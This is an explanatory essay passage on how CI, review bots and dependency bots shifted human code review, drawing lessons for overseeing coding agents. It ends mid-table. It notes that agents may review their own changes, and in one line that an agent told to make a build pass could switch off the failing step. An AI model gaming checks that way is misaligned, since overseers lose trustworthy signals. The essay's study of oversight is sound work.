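# How earlier developer automation redistributed human attention, and what it predicts for the oversight of coding agents

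## What did developers check by hand, and how can a loss of attention be measured?

In code review, someone other than the author looks over a change to a program before it goes in. Open-source projects and many companies do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that are open to discussion and checks before they are merged, or accepted. The people with the right to merge are the project's maintainers. GitHub, the website where much of this work happens, records who proposed, commented on and approved each change, and when.

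Between about 2011 and 2024, software teams handed much of their checking to services that ran tests and bots that proposed updates to outside libraries or commented on changes. Now coding agents, systems built on language models that plan, write and submit code changes with little human input, also do much of the writing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. How much of that code does a person still look at, and which parts? The earlier automation left more than a decade of records of what people do when a machine takes over some of the checking, but these records contain only what people typed and clicked, so they don't measure attention directly.

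### One pull request, from submission to merge

In a hypothetical case, a contributor to a photo-gallery program wants it to export albums as PDF files. She copies the project's code, writes the feature in her copy, and opens a pull request asking the maintainers to accept her change.

A maintainer could first check whether the code builds, meaning whether the source still turns into a running program. Without automation, he has to download her version and try it. Then he can run the project's tests, small programs that exercise the code and compare the results with the expected ones. He can also export an album himself and open the file. He can read the code for style, including naming, layout and the project's conventions. Her feature relies on a PDF library written by somebody else (a dependency), and he could check who maintains it and whether it has known security holes. He can also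 ask whether the design is good or will cause trouble in two years, and whether a photo gallery needs PDF export at all.

In *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues report a spring 2014 survey of 749 people who merge pull requests on GitHub. Three quarters said their projects explicitly review every contribution. Asked for their top three reasons to reject one, 85% picked poor technical quality, 55% failing tests and 48% a breach of project conventions. In free-text answers about what decides acceptance, they wrote about code quality and style, then about fit with the project's goals and technical design. One respondent, asked about tools for judging quality, answered "good eyes and many eyes". Some tried the change by hand when the automated tests left them unconvinced.

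None of the categories that Gousios and colleagues drew from the answers concerns the safety of outside libraries. This suggests that developers were already doing little to check it before bots became involved, but the evidence is weak because the researchers didn't ask about it directly.

Different people can do different checks. Google's book on software engineering describes a common two-step arrangement. A colleague first checks that the code is correct, and the owner of that part of the code base then decides whether the change belongs there, without having to check each line in detail.

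### Checking, writing, reporting

Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* (Guo and Leitner, 2019) describes a sequence in which the service merges the pull request into a test branch, runs the tests there, and shows whether anything broke before people review the code. Some teams enforce that order; a developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green." CI spread early among busy projects. Three quarters of the projects in the survey by Gousios and colleagues already used it, while only 18% used coverage reports, which show how much of the code the tests run.

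CI runs tests automatically, but it depends on people having written tests worth running. Soares, Sizilio and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development*, a review of 101 studies, list automated developer tests among the practices that standard definitions of CI require, and note that actual set-ups differ widely. A passing build can therefore mean far more in one project than in another.

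Dependency bots, such as Greenkeeper, Dependabot and Renovate, write changes themselves. When a new version of a project's PDF library comes out, the bot opens a pull request that updates it. A developer who once had to notice the release and make the edit now only has to judge the bot's edit.

*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) defines review bots as bots that analyse things like code style, test coverage and code quality, and usually post an outside service's output as a comment. Its example is the Codecov bot. Once the tests have passed, the bot posts the percentage by which the change raises or lowers coverage, lists the affected files, and leaves the decision to the maintainer.

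A coding agent can do all three jobs. It can write the PDF feature, pick the library, run the tests and fix what fails, and the same product can also serve as an automated reviewer, a language-model system that reviews code changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers four products that both write and review pull requests (GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Devin and Amazon Q). In its data, Copilot reviewed 166,442 pull requests that Copilot had also written, about eight times as many as it reviewed from other agents. The older tools each automated one part of the process and left a person working alongside. When an agent product both writes and reviews a change, no step needs a person unless a rule requires one.

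### Traces of attention

Researchers cannot see maintainers reading, so they count the traces that reviews leave. *Can We Benchmark Code Review Studies?* (2019) catalogues many such metrics, including response lag and the proportions of changes accepted without discussion, after a hasty review, or on the author's own approval. Each common measure is misleading in a different way.

Review coverage is the share of merged changes that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. A two-second click and a two-hour reading count equally. Some studies therefore separate out human approvals without comment. This is an improvement, but an approval without comment doesn't show that nobody read the change closely. A maintainer may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and the code owner in Google's two-step arrangement may approve without comment because somebody else has already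 done the close reading.

Coverage can also miss reviews that took place. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) counts only reviews made through GitHub's web interface and leaves out projects that merge with Git directly. In the survey by Gousios and colleagues, 52 respondents said they reviewed code in some other way, and one maintainer discussed pull requests over video calls.

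Comments per change seem to be a richer measure of attention, provided bot comments are excluded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where review bots produced about half of all comment events, so an unfiltered count could rise even as people commented less. Human comments also need sorting, because some, such as "Rebase this and rerun the tests", steer an agent rather than assess the code. Human comments can also fall while maintainers care about tests as much as before, for example if a coverage bot takes over the "please add tests" comment they used to write twice a week.

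Another measure is comments per thousand lines, which adjusts for the size of the change. A 200-line pull request that draws four comments has a rate of 20 per thousand lines, while a 600-line pull request that draws four comments has a rate of 6.7. The lower rate doesn't show whether the reviewer read the larger pull request less carefully or read it just as carefully and found no more problems.

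Bodkin and colleagues computed the measure for prominent open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, counting people's inline comments on changes that people had reviewed. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell to 46% of its starting level on pull requests with no detected AI use, excluding accounts that submit in bulk, and to 36% on those with detected AI use. Over the same period, the code submitted by the median regular contributor grew to 2.83 times its starting level. If the number of comments had stayed constant, that growth alone would have cut the rate to 35%. The comparison is rough, since one figure pools all the reviewed changes and the other is a median across contributors. Still, the drop is about what one would expect if people wrote as many comments as before on far more code. The code per comment has more than doubled, which can be a problem even if reviewers have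 not lost interest. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention, and warn that stable metrics do not prove good understanding, nor do changed ones prove bad understanding.

Response time, usually measured as the wait until the first human reaction, mostly reflects how busy people are. When Gousios and colleagues asked what delays a decision, the most common answer was reviewer availability. Average response time also leaves out reviewers who never respond, and according to *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018), between 16% and 66% of patches had at least one invited reviewer who did not respond. A fast response could mean an eager reviewer, a tiny change or approval without careful review.

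The approval rate may be the most misleading of these measures. It rises when reviewers become less careful, but it also rises when CI works as intended, catching broken changes early so that authors fix them before a person looks.

### Was it the tool?

If a project gets fewer human comments in the year after it adopts a bot, we can't attribute the drop to the bot without some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

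The method that much of this literature uses is regression discontinuity. Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues, in *The Impact of Continuous Integration on Other Software Development Practices*, brought it to the study of CI in 2017, and Wessel and colleagues later applied it to 1,194 projects that adopted review bots. It fits one straight line to the months before adoption and another to the months after:

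y = a + b·time + c·adoption + d·time since adoption + controls

Here y is the outcome in a given month, such as the number of human comments. The starting level is a, and b is the monthly trend before adoption. The adoption variable is 0 before the tool arrives and 1 afterwards, so c is the sudden jump at adoption. Time since adoption is 0 until the tool arrives and then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so d is the change in the trend, which becomes b + d after adoption.

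In an invented example, a growing project gets 102 human comments in month 1 and two more each month after that, so a = 100 and b = 2. It adopts a bot after month 12. Comments drop by 20 at once (c = −20), and the monthly change goes from a rise of two to a fall of one (d = −3).

| Month | Months since adoption | If the old trend had continued | With the bot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
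| 12 | 0 | 124 | 124 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 126 | 103 | −23 |
| 18 | 6 | 136 | 98 | −38 |
| 24 | 12 | 148 | 92 | −56 |

The average fell from 113 comments a month in the first year to 97.5 in the second, a drop of 15.5. But the project was growing, and if the old trend had continued, the second-year average would have been 39.5 higher. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore miss more than half of the shortfall.

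The controls account for other things that affect the outcome. If this project also received fewer pull requests in its second year, comments would fall even if everyone read just as carefully, so the equation should include the number of pull requests. Zhao and colleagues controlled for features such as project size and age, and gave each project its own baseline.

Everything in the third column of the table is a forecast that assumes the old trend would have continued. The forecast can be wrong if something else changed in the same month. Zhao and colleagues noticed that projects were adopting CI during larger clean-ups, with new build tools and reorganised folders, so they dropped the 30 days around adoption and used twelve 30-day windows on each side. This excludes the disruption of the move itself but not any lasting effect of the new folders. The trend also may not be a straight line.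 When Guo and Leitner fitted such models to the time that 87 projects took to merge pull requests, no linear or simple curved fit explained more than 35% of the variation in any project. A forecast from such a poor fit deserves little confidence, and the obvious remedy is to look at projects that never adopted the tool.

Difference-in-differences does this by subtracting the change in projects that do not adopt a tool from the change in projects that do. Suppose comments per pull request fall from 5.0 to 4.0 in projects that adopt a bot, and from 5.2 to 4.7 over the same months in projects that do not. The first drop is 1.0 and the second is 0.5, so the estimated effect of the bot is −0.5. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without the bot, the adopters would have changed by as much as the others did. Adoption dates usually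 differ, and then the design is "staggered", with time measured from each adopter's own date. Early adopters make poor comparisons for late ones, because the tool has already changed them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, handles this by comparing maintainers who have the tool only with maintainers who do not have it yet.

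### What happened in projects without CI

*(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects* (Baltes, Knack and colleagues, 2018) shows how a comparison group can change a finding. Advocates of CI tell developers to make small commits (saved sets of changes) and integrate them often. Baltes and colleagues compared the year before the first automated build with the year after in 93 Java and Ruby projects that had adopted Travis CI, then a popular service.

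Most of the expected changes did not happen. The median project went from 2.5 commits a week to 2.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical commit touched one file both before and after CI. Lines changed per file fell from 7.8 to 7.0, a statistically significant but negligible drop. Only the merge ratio, the share of commits that merge other commits, changed noticeably. Its median rose from 0.14 to 0.19, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier study had also found more merging after CI. On their own, these findings would suggest that CI changes how teams integrate their work.

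The researchers also looked at projects without CI. From a random sample of 800, they kept those with enough activity, removed 70 that had CI configuration files, and were left with 60. These projects had no adoption date, so the researchers split each history at its midpoint and compared the year before with the year after. The median merge ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

The projects that did not adopt CI changed by 0.07, and the adopters changed by 0.05. Subtracting the first change from the second, which Baltes and colleagues did not do, gives a CI effect of −0.02, the opposite sign from the before-and-after result. This number is unreliable because it is a difference between medians from two small samples, and the estimate for the comparison group is noisy. But because projects without CI changed by a similar amount, the before-and-after result is not evidence of an effect of CI. Baltes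 and colleagues suggest that projects merge more as they grow and mature, or that everyone on GitHub was moving to pull requests in those years.

A comparison group can also support a finding. Guo and Leitner assigned a mock adoption date to 28 projects that had never used CI. They set it 38% of the way through each project's life, the average point at which real adopters had started. After the mock date, 28% of these projects merged pull requests faster, compared with 29.4% of the projects that had adopted CI, so there is little sign that CI sped up merging. However, the number of pull requests handled per release rose after adoption in the CI projects and did not rise in the comparison group.

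Good comparison groups are hard to find, however. Guo and Leitner found only 28 projects because hardly any prominent project had gone without CI by then, and they note that these projects may differ from others in mindset and goals. Studies of coding agents face the same shortage. In the company that He and colleagues followed, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last model release in the study.

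## What did people stop checking when tests ran automatically, and what went wrong?

When CI took over building and testing, people hoped reviewers would use the time they saved to consider questions no test can answer, such as whether the design will cause trouble later. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) examined whether this happened in 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI.

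### Less talk, just as many revisions

Wessel and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that after adoption people made fewer comments on pull requests, both general ones and ones on particular lines of code. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* reports a drop of about one review comment per pull request. The projects already had a lot of discussion, because the code that the researchers published with the paper, *code_reviews*, selects only projects with more than 1,000 general comments on their pull requests.

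The trend in the commits that developers added after opening a pull request did not change with CI, so better initial code that needed fewer revisions can't explain the fall in discussion. Developers revised their changes about as much as before, but people wrote less about them, which is why Cassee and colleagues call CI a silent helper.

The most likely reason is that the red mark on a failed build replaced comments such as "this breaks the album test", and the author pushes the same fix either way. If that is all that happened, nothing was lost. But the totals would also be the same if reviewers asked for fewer design changes while failing tests prompted more small fixes.

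The paper shows that discussion decreased, but not that attention moved to design. To show that, researchers would have to sort comments by subject and find that people wrote more about design than before. A larger share of comments about design would not be enough. If a typical pull request went from two comments about broken tests and three about design to one about tests and three about design, design's share would rise from 60% to 75% even though the number of design comments stayed the same. The study also has no comparison group, since all 685 projects adopted CI.

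Developers' accounts are mixed. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, 58% of 578 statements about CI and code review said that CI influences review, and 15% said that it does not. Automation was the most common theme, with 139 mentions, while higher confidence came up 43 times and faster review only 15 times. Higher confidence could improve or weaken review, because a reviewer who trusts the tests might focus on the design or might approve the change without checking further.

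### Did people wait for the tests to pass?

Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analyzed 578,000 builds (single runs of CI) from pull requests in more than 1,000 open-source projects. They report that reviewers comment more on changes whose tests have passed, and conclude that passing builds encourage more review than failing ones. We would expect this if reviewers use CI results to decide what deserves their time.

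Their own numbers give this little support. Review comments were attached to about 41% of the builds that passed and about 41% of the builds whose tests failed. The comparison is also a poor test of the idea, because the comments attached to a build were generally written before it ran.

A second analysis has the events in the right order. Rahman and Roy found 8,870 pull requests in which the number of comments changed after a build, and in 64% of them that build had passed. Across all builds, 69% passed. People therefore commented after passing builds about as often as one would expect if they ignored the result. This comparison is rough, since one figure counts pull requests and the other counts builds. Some teams do wait for a passing build, as the developer quoted earlier said of his own, but it doesn't look like the general habit in this data.

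In the same paper, the quarter of projects that built most often had 1.50 comments per build, compared with 0.84 in the quarter that built least often. The paper treats comment counts as a sign of review quality and suggests that frequent builds improve it. It seems at least as likely that busy projects have both more builds and more reviewers.

### More changes merged, and waits that kept growing

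*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, by Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, compared 246 projects in the year before and the year after they adopted Travis CI. With controls for factors such as team size, project age and popularity, projects with CI merged 20.5% more pull requests from core developers each month and rejected fewer. The paper reports a 42.3% drop in rejections, but its regression coefficient of −0.353 implies about 30% (e^−0.353 ≈ 0.70). By the same calculation, rejections of outside contributors' pull requests fell by about 21%, while the number merged did not clearly change.

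It's unclear whether the extra volume let more bugs through. In the 42 projects that labelled their bug reports consistently, core developers reported 48% more bugs after CI was adopted, while reports from users showed no significant change. Vasilescu and colleagues take this to mean that CI helps teams find bugs and doesn't harm the quality that users experience. The second claim is weaker than it sounds. Users reported fewer than one bug per project per month on average, and the uncertainty range runs from about a fifth fewer user-reported bugs to about three quarters more, so the data don't rule out a sizeable decline in quality.

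Zhao and colleagues found less encouraging results. The number of pull requests that projects closed was growing by about 3% a month before CI. It didn't jump at adoption, and afterwards it stopped growing. Pull requests also took longer and longer to close, even though the typical merge shrank from about 405 changed lines just after adoption to 263 a year later, and smaller changes should be quicker to judge.

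A shortage of reviewers fits the lengthening waits better than a slow Travis CI, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a possible cause and three of their survey respondents complained about. The waits were already lengthening before the projects adopted Travis CI, and adoption made no detectable difference to the trend. Maintainers also named a shortage of reviewers most often when Gousios and colleagues asked them about delays.

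Guo and Leitner's comparison supports the same conclusion, since merging sped up about as rarely with CI as without it. Of another 54 CI projects they examined, only 19.5% merged faster after adoption. Most projects seem to merge more slowly over time, and there is no good reason to credit or blame CI for changes in merge speed.

Zhao and colleagues' findings on volume seem to contradict the increases that the other two studies found, but all three may be right. If a project grows until it adopts CI and then levels off, its average is higher in the year after adoption than in the year before, even though CI did not start the growth. Guo and Leitner's comparison projects showed no such increase, but that may be because growing projects are the ones that decide they need CI.

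There is therefore little evidence on how CI changed human review. People wrote fewer comments, probably because CI made some of them unnecessary. They merged changes no faster, and projects handled more changes. None of this shows that reviewers paid more attention to design. CI's effects on how people treat test results are much easier to see.

### Flaky tests and the rerun button

A flaky test is one that can pass or fail on the same code. Suppose the photo-gallery program has a test that exports an album as a PDF and downloads a font to do so. If the font server is slow, the test fails and so does the build, although nobody has broken anything. Developers usually press a button to run the build again.

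*Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) measured how often developers restart builds. Travis CI erased a build's original result when someone restarted it, so the researchers had to record builds as they happened. From October to December 2019, they collected 3.3 million builds and found that developers had restarted 56,522 of them, or 1.72%. That is an undercount, because their program missed builds that someone restarted within seconds.

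Of 8,384 restarted builds that had failed on tests, 4,586 (55%) then passed. Restarting usually worked, so developers learn to keep doing it. The share of false alarms among all test failures may not be 55%, because developers mostly restarted builds they had doubts about.

Restarting builds also takes time. More than half of the restarts came within an hour of the first run, which suggests that developers were waiting for the result. The median pull request with a restarted build took 48 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the others. Durieux and colleagues say that restarts slow merging threefold, but some of the gap must come from the pull requests themselves, since a large, awkward change is more likely both to fail in a strange way and to need a long review.

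The problem persists on GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) covers 1,960 Java projects over most of a year. In that study, 3.2% of builds were rerun, nearly twice the Travis CI figure, but two thirds of those were builds that GitHub had held until a maintainer approved them. Excluding those leaves 52,610 reruns, about 1.1% of all builds. In 68% of them, at least one part of the build both passed and failed on the same code.

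Flaky tests caused 65% of these failures, and network trouble caused another 16%. Most flaky builds changed their result on the first rerun, but 10,406 needed more than one rerun, and extreme cases needed up to 20. Someone who reruns a build that many times is presumably no longer checking whether the code is right.

A test failure that disappears on a rerun sometimes comes from a real fault in the product. Ge and Zhang attribute 0.88% of flaky failures to interference between concurrent tasks, and in all 15 cases they inspected, the failure disappeared on a rerun. This kind of fault can be in the test or in the product, where users will occasionally encounter it. If a real fault makes half of all runs fail, and a team accepts the first green build in up to three attempts, the team will accept a build containing the fault 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

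### When ignoring a red build makes sense

When enough build failures are false alarms, ignoring them can be sensible rather than careless.

Suppose a project has 1,000 proposed changes, 20 of which contain a fault that the tests reliably catch. It also has 200 slightly flaky tests, each of which fails for no good reason once in 1,000 runs. The chance that at least one of these flaky tests fails in a given build is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

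If f is the share of changes with a real fault and a is the false-alarm rate, then:

share of red builds with a real fault = f / (f + (1 − f)·a)

| Situation | False alarms | Real faults | Share of red builds with a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| False-alarm rate of 18% | 178 | 20 | 10% |
| False-alarm rate of 18%, counting only builds that fail twice | 32 | 20 | 38% |

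Suppose that investigating a red build takes half an hour, and that repairing a fault takes four hours if it gets into the product. When there are few false alarms, each investigation saves 2.7 hours on average (67% of four hours) and is well worth the time. When there are many, it saves an average of only 24 minutes, less than the half hour it takes. A team that stops investigating then saves time overall, but lets all 20 faults into the product.

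The last row shows why people like the rerun button. One rerun removes most of the false alarms with almost no human effort, and a fault that fails every time will still show up. So rerunning once is a good policy for most faults, but not for intermittent ones.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how much time each fault takes up. If one of the 20 is a security hole that takes 400 hours to clean up, the average per fault rises from 4 hours to nearly 24, and investigating every red build is worthwhile again. The team won't see this in its daily work, because red builds will keep turning out to be false alarms until the serious one arrives. Projects that merge dependency updates automatically when the tests pass have even less protection, because they may have no one checking the updates at all.

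### Failures inside green builds

A project can also configure CI to ignore a failure. Travis CI let maintainers allow certain jobs to fail, such as a test run on an experimental version of the programming language. The build was then reported as passing even if those jobs failed.

*Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba and colleagues, 2018) examined 3.7 million build jobs from 1,276 projects. It found that 12% of passing builds contained a failure that the project's developers had chosen to ignore. On average, 9% of builds had a misleading or incorrect outcome.

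Many of these decisions are reasonable. No one wants to block a bug fix because it fails on a language version that isn't out yet. But the maintainer makes the decision once, in a settings file, and it applies to every later build. A reviewer who sees only the green mark has no reason to look further. This differs from growing tired of alarms, because the failures no longer raise an alarm after the first decision.

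Any study that counts every green build as a passing test run will be wrong about some builds, and so will any reviewer who reads green that way.

### Builds that stay red

*Stuck on Red* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of unrepaired failures, collected 30.9 million GitHub Actions runs from almost 44,000 repositories between February and September 2026. It left out runs on pull requests and looked only at each project's main branch, where a failure affects everybody.

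A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as "build the program and run the tests". A failing streak is an unbroken series of failures of the same workflow. About one run in ten failed, and three quarters of the failures came directly after another failure of the same workflow.

Most streaks were short. Two thirds ended at the next run, and the median streak lasted about two hours. But one in five lasted more than a day, and these made up 91.7% of all the time that workflows spent failing. The 4.5% that lasted more than a week made up 67.7%. So although a typical failure is gone within hours, a workflow that is failing on a random afternoon has probably been failing for a long time.

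Long failing streaks also occur in projects that are still active. In workflows that run on a timer, developers made new commits during 74.4% of the failing streaks that lasted more than a week.

Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues suggest that people who keep committing after a scheduled workflow fails may not know about the failure. GitHub notifies only the person who last changed the workflow's schedule, and only if that person has opted in. That person may have left the project years ago. If the committers don't know, reducing false alarms would not help, but sending the alert to someone else might. Some of the commits were probably attempts at a repair, since commits made during a failure changed the failing workflow's own file about twice as often as commits made in normal development.

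Only 43% of the workflows run tests, and others do things like publish documentation or label pull requests, so not all of these streaks reflect neglected tests. When the researchers read the logs of 100 streaks, they found that failing tests had started 21 and problems with the network or an outside service had started 22.

Rerunning a failed build was much less likely to work after repeated failures. After one failure, the next run on the same code passed 57.7% of the time, but after six or more, it passed only 3.5% of the time. A sixth failure therefore almost certainly means that something has to change, whether in the code, the workflow or a service it relies on. People who have learned to dismiss first failures because reruns often pass will be wrong to dismiss repeated ones.

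When a workflow is already red, developers can't tell from its status that something new has broken. If the album test has been failing since Monday and someone breaks the login page on Wednesday, the build is red on both days. *Test Alert Snooze* (Shirakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that kept failing over several commits in 27 Python and Java projects. According to a summary by Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues, these repeated failures occurred in only four of the projects but made up 42.9% of all test failures, and the commits developers made in the meantime were rarely bug fixes.

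So most of the projects in that sample did not leave tests failing, but a few did so a lot. *Stuck on Red* also describes a study of 21 repositories by Khatami and colleagues, which found that developers most commonly responded to a failure by fixing it within minutes or hours. Leaving tests failing seems to be common in particular projects and workflows rather than among developers in general.

### The file that runs the tests

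CI also created a new kind of code for people to check. A workflow file lists the commands to run, the events that trigger them and the permissions they get. It often has access to secrets, such as the password needed to publish a new release. Most workflow files also call "actions", ready-made steps that someone else wrote and maintains, so the project runs other people's code in the same environment as its own passwords.

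None of the studies above measured how closely people read these files, but they do show that people seldom change them. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that only 2.8% of the changes between two successful runs touched the workflow's own file, compared with 9.2% of the changes that ended a failing streak. People are therefore more likely to edit these files when a build is failing and they want it to pass. Such an edit may correct a setting, or it may switch off the failing step. The researchers counted which files changed, not what the edits did, so we don't know how common each is. A coding agent told to make the build pass has the same two options.

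In March 2025, attackers exploited this trust by taking over tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to GitHub's security advisory. Projects usually refer to an action by a version tag, such as "v45", which the action's owner can move from one commit to another. The attackers moved many of the existing tags to a malicious commit. Workflows that used those tags then ran a script that copied secrets from the machine's memory and printed them in the build log. In public repositories, anyone could read those logs. The exposure lasted from 14 to 15 March.

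The affected projects did not check whether the tag "v45" still pointed to the same code as it had the week before. Reading pull requests more carefully would not have caught the change, because the projects' workflow files stayed the same and there was no pull request to read. Even a line-by-line review of the action's source code when a project adopted it would have found only harmless code, because the tag was pointed elsewhere later.

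GitHub holds back builds from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them, because otherwise a stranger could use a pull request to run any program on the project's CI machines. In Ge and Zhang's data, 102,878 builds waited for approval, for a median of 1.5 hours and an average of 20 hours. Automatic testing thus gave maintainers something new to approve, but the records don't show whether they read the code first.

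### Quarantine, required checks and pinned versions

Teams have several ways to respond to these failures, and the evidence that they work is patchy.

One remedy is to quarantine flaky tests, so that CI still runs them but their failures no longer turn the build red. In the invented project above, suppose the team quarantines 150 of its 200 flaky tests. The false-alarm rate drops from 18% to 5%, which reduces the number of false alarms from 178 to 48. If the other tests still catch all 20 faults, the share of red builds with a real fault rises from 10% to 29%. Under the earlier assumptions, investigating a red build is worthwhile again. But if only the quarantined tests would have caught five of the faults, those five now get merged because the build shows green.

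Quarantining tests works as a temporary measure if someone repairs them and puts them back. Otherwise, the project has agreed to ignore their failures, like those that Gallaba and colleagues found inside passing builds.

Software can help developers decide which failures to distrust. Ge and Zhang built a detector that uses the log and the code change to estimate whether a failed job is flaky. It beat the best earlier method by up to 20.3% on F1, a score that combines how many flaky failures a tool finds with how often its flaky labels are correct. To label their data, they reran failed jobs up to ten times, but when they read 50 jobs that had failed all ten times, they found that four were flaky, so even ten reruns can miss a flaky job. They tested the detector on past failures, so it is unclear whether developers who use it would catch more real faults, and they might just dismiss failures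 faster.

A required check blocks a merge until a chosen part of CI has passed. Maintainers already took failures seriously before checks were required. In earlier research that Guo and Leitner cite, breaking the build raised the likelihood of rejection by 89.6%. No study discussed here compares projects before and after they made a check compulsory, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Required checks also don't reduce false alarms. If a flaky test blocks an urgent fix, the developer's quickest option is to rerun it, so a compulsory check may well lead to more rerunning until the build passes.

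Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues propose that GitHub address failure streaks that last for days by alerting a project's active developers when a workflow is still failing after a day, and by pausing timed runs that keep failing on the same code. Maintainers can already do something similar by adding a step that opens an issue when a timed run fails. GitHub's product team confirmed to the researchers that it regularly sees such problems. The proposal is untested, but it targets the streaks that make up nine tenths of the failing time and would add few new alerts.

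The case for pinning is the clearest. A project pins an action by referring to it by the full identifier of one commit instead of by a tag. Nobody can move that identifier to other code, so projects that had pinned tj-actions/changed-files to an earlier, harmless commit kept running that commit throughout the attack. This protection doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. It has gaps, since a pinned action may itself call other actions by tag. A pinned action also gets no security fixes until somebody changes the identifier. Many projects leave that job to a dependency bot, whose pull request shows the reviewer one long string of letters and digits replacing another.

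## What did dependency bots do to the scrutiny of outside code?

A pull request from a dependency bot can be as short as one changed version number. When the photo-gallery program's PDF library goes from version 2.3.4 to 2.3.5, thousands of lines in the library may have changed, but none of them appear in the pull request. The maintainer sees two version numbers, a test result and, if the bot could find them, the library's release notes.

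GitHub estimates in *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* that keeping up with updates without the bot would have taken a full-time team of engineers, who can now build features and fix bugs instead. There isn't much sign that engineers also use some of the saved time to look at what the updates contain.

### More updates, and two complaints

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared three groups of JavaScript projects. Greenkeeper, an early dependency bot, opened pull requests in 2,578 of them. Another 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their dependencies were out of date, and 1,273 used neither.

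Projects that used Greenkeeper updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects with neither Greenkeeper nor a badge. Projects with a badge updated theirs 1.4 times as often, although a badge edits nothing and sends no notices. Projects chose their own tools, and the Greenkeeper group had about twice as many stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) as the group with no tool, so some of the difference probably comes from keener maintainers.

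Greenkeeper projects also reverted to older versions 35% more often, on average after only two or three days. Mirhosseini and Parnin take this as a sign that the updates had broken something. But updates rose by more than reversals did, so the bot's updates don't seem to have caused problems more often than updates people made themselves.

Developers merged only 32% of the bot's pull requests that CI had tested and 27% of those it had not. Failing tests can't be the main reason most went unmerged, because only 24% of the builds failed. Even if every merged pull request had passed its tests, developers would still have left more than half of the passing ones unmerged.

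Mirhosseini and Parnin describe two complaints that help explain this. One is suspicion of updates, which a single bad experience can create. A developer who had run into nasty bugs after an update asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" The other is notification fatigue. Developers expected to ignore or be annoyed by another source of alerts, and one complained of "too many darn notifications".

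The 62 developers who answered the survey worried most about updates that break things, understanding what a change implies, and adapting their own code. They worried least about keeping track of new releases, the only one of these tasks that Greenkeeper had automated.

The low merge rate exaggerates the neglect, however. Developers complained that library authors sometimes publish three to five releases in a row, each correcting the last. A maintainer who merges only the last of five such updates has a merge rate of 20%, even though the project is fully up to date.

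### Alarms about the wrong thing

Greenkeeper's makers redesigned the bot to send fewer pull requests by relying on version ranges, according to Neighbourhoodie (2025), the company where it began. A project can declare that it accepts any version of a library from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A new release inside that range then reaches the program's users without anybody editing a file. According to Greenkeeper's documentation, the bot opened a pull request only for releases outside the range. For a release inside it, the bot opened an issue (an entry in the project's list of problems) if the tests failed.

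If the tests passed, nobody had to decide anything. The new code simply arrived the next time someone installed the program.

Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, collected 93,196 issues opened by Greenkeeper in 9,632 projects. They report that in a typical project, Greenkeeper opened half of all issues, counting from its first one. Across all the projects and their whole histories, the share is about 14%, because large projects had many other issues.

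Developers commented on only 9.3% of the bot's issues, compared with 74.6% of the others. They closed about four in five of each kind. A developer who closes an issue without commenting may have fixed the problem or dismissed it unread, and the records don't show which. Where developers did comment, 47.8% of the comments pointed to a fix and 19.8% said the alarm was false.

The true share of false alarms was probably much higher than one in five. On 80% of its alarms, Greenkeeper reported that it had put the old version of the library back and run the tests again. If the update had caused the failure, the tests should then have passed, but more than two thirds of these attempts failed. Rombaut and colleagues traced some of these failures to problems unrelated to the update, such as a badly configured CI service. Flaky tests can also cause them. More than half of all the bot's alarms may therefore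 have been false.

After the redesign, the bot raised issues only for updates that failed CI, but CI also failed for many reasons unrelated to the updates. As an unintended result, developers who learned to ignore these issues were often right to do so.

### Dependabot and the four-hour merge

Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019 and later built into its site, looks far more successful. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined about 540,000 of its pull requests in 1,823 popular, active projects and surveyed 131 developers.

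| Kind of update | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to merge | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
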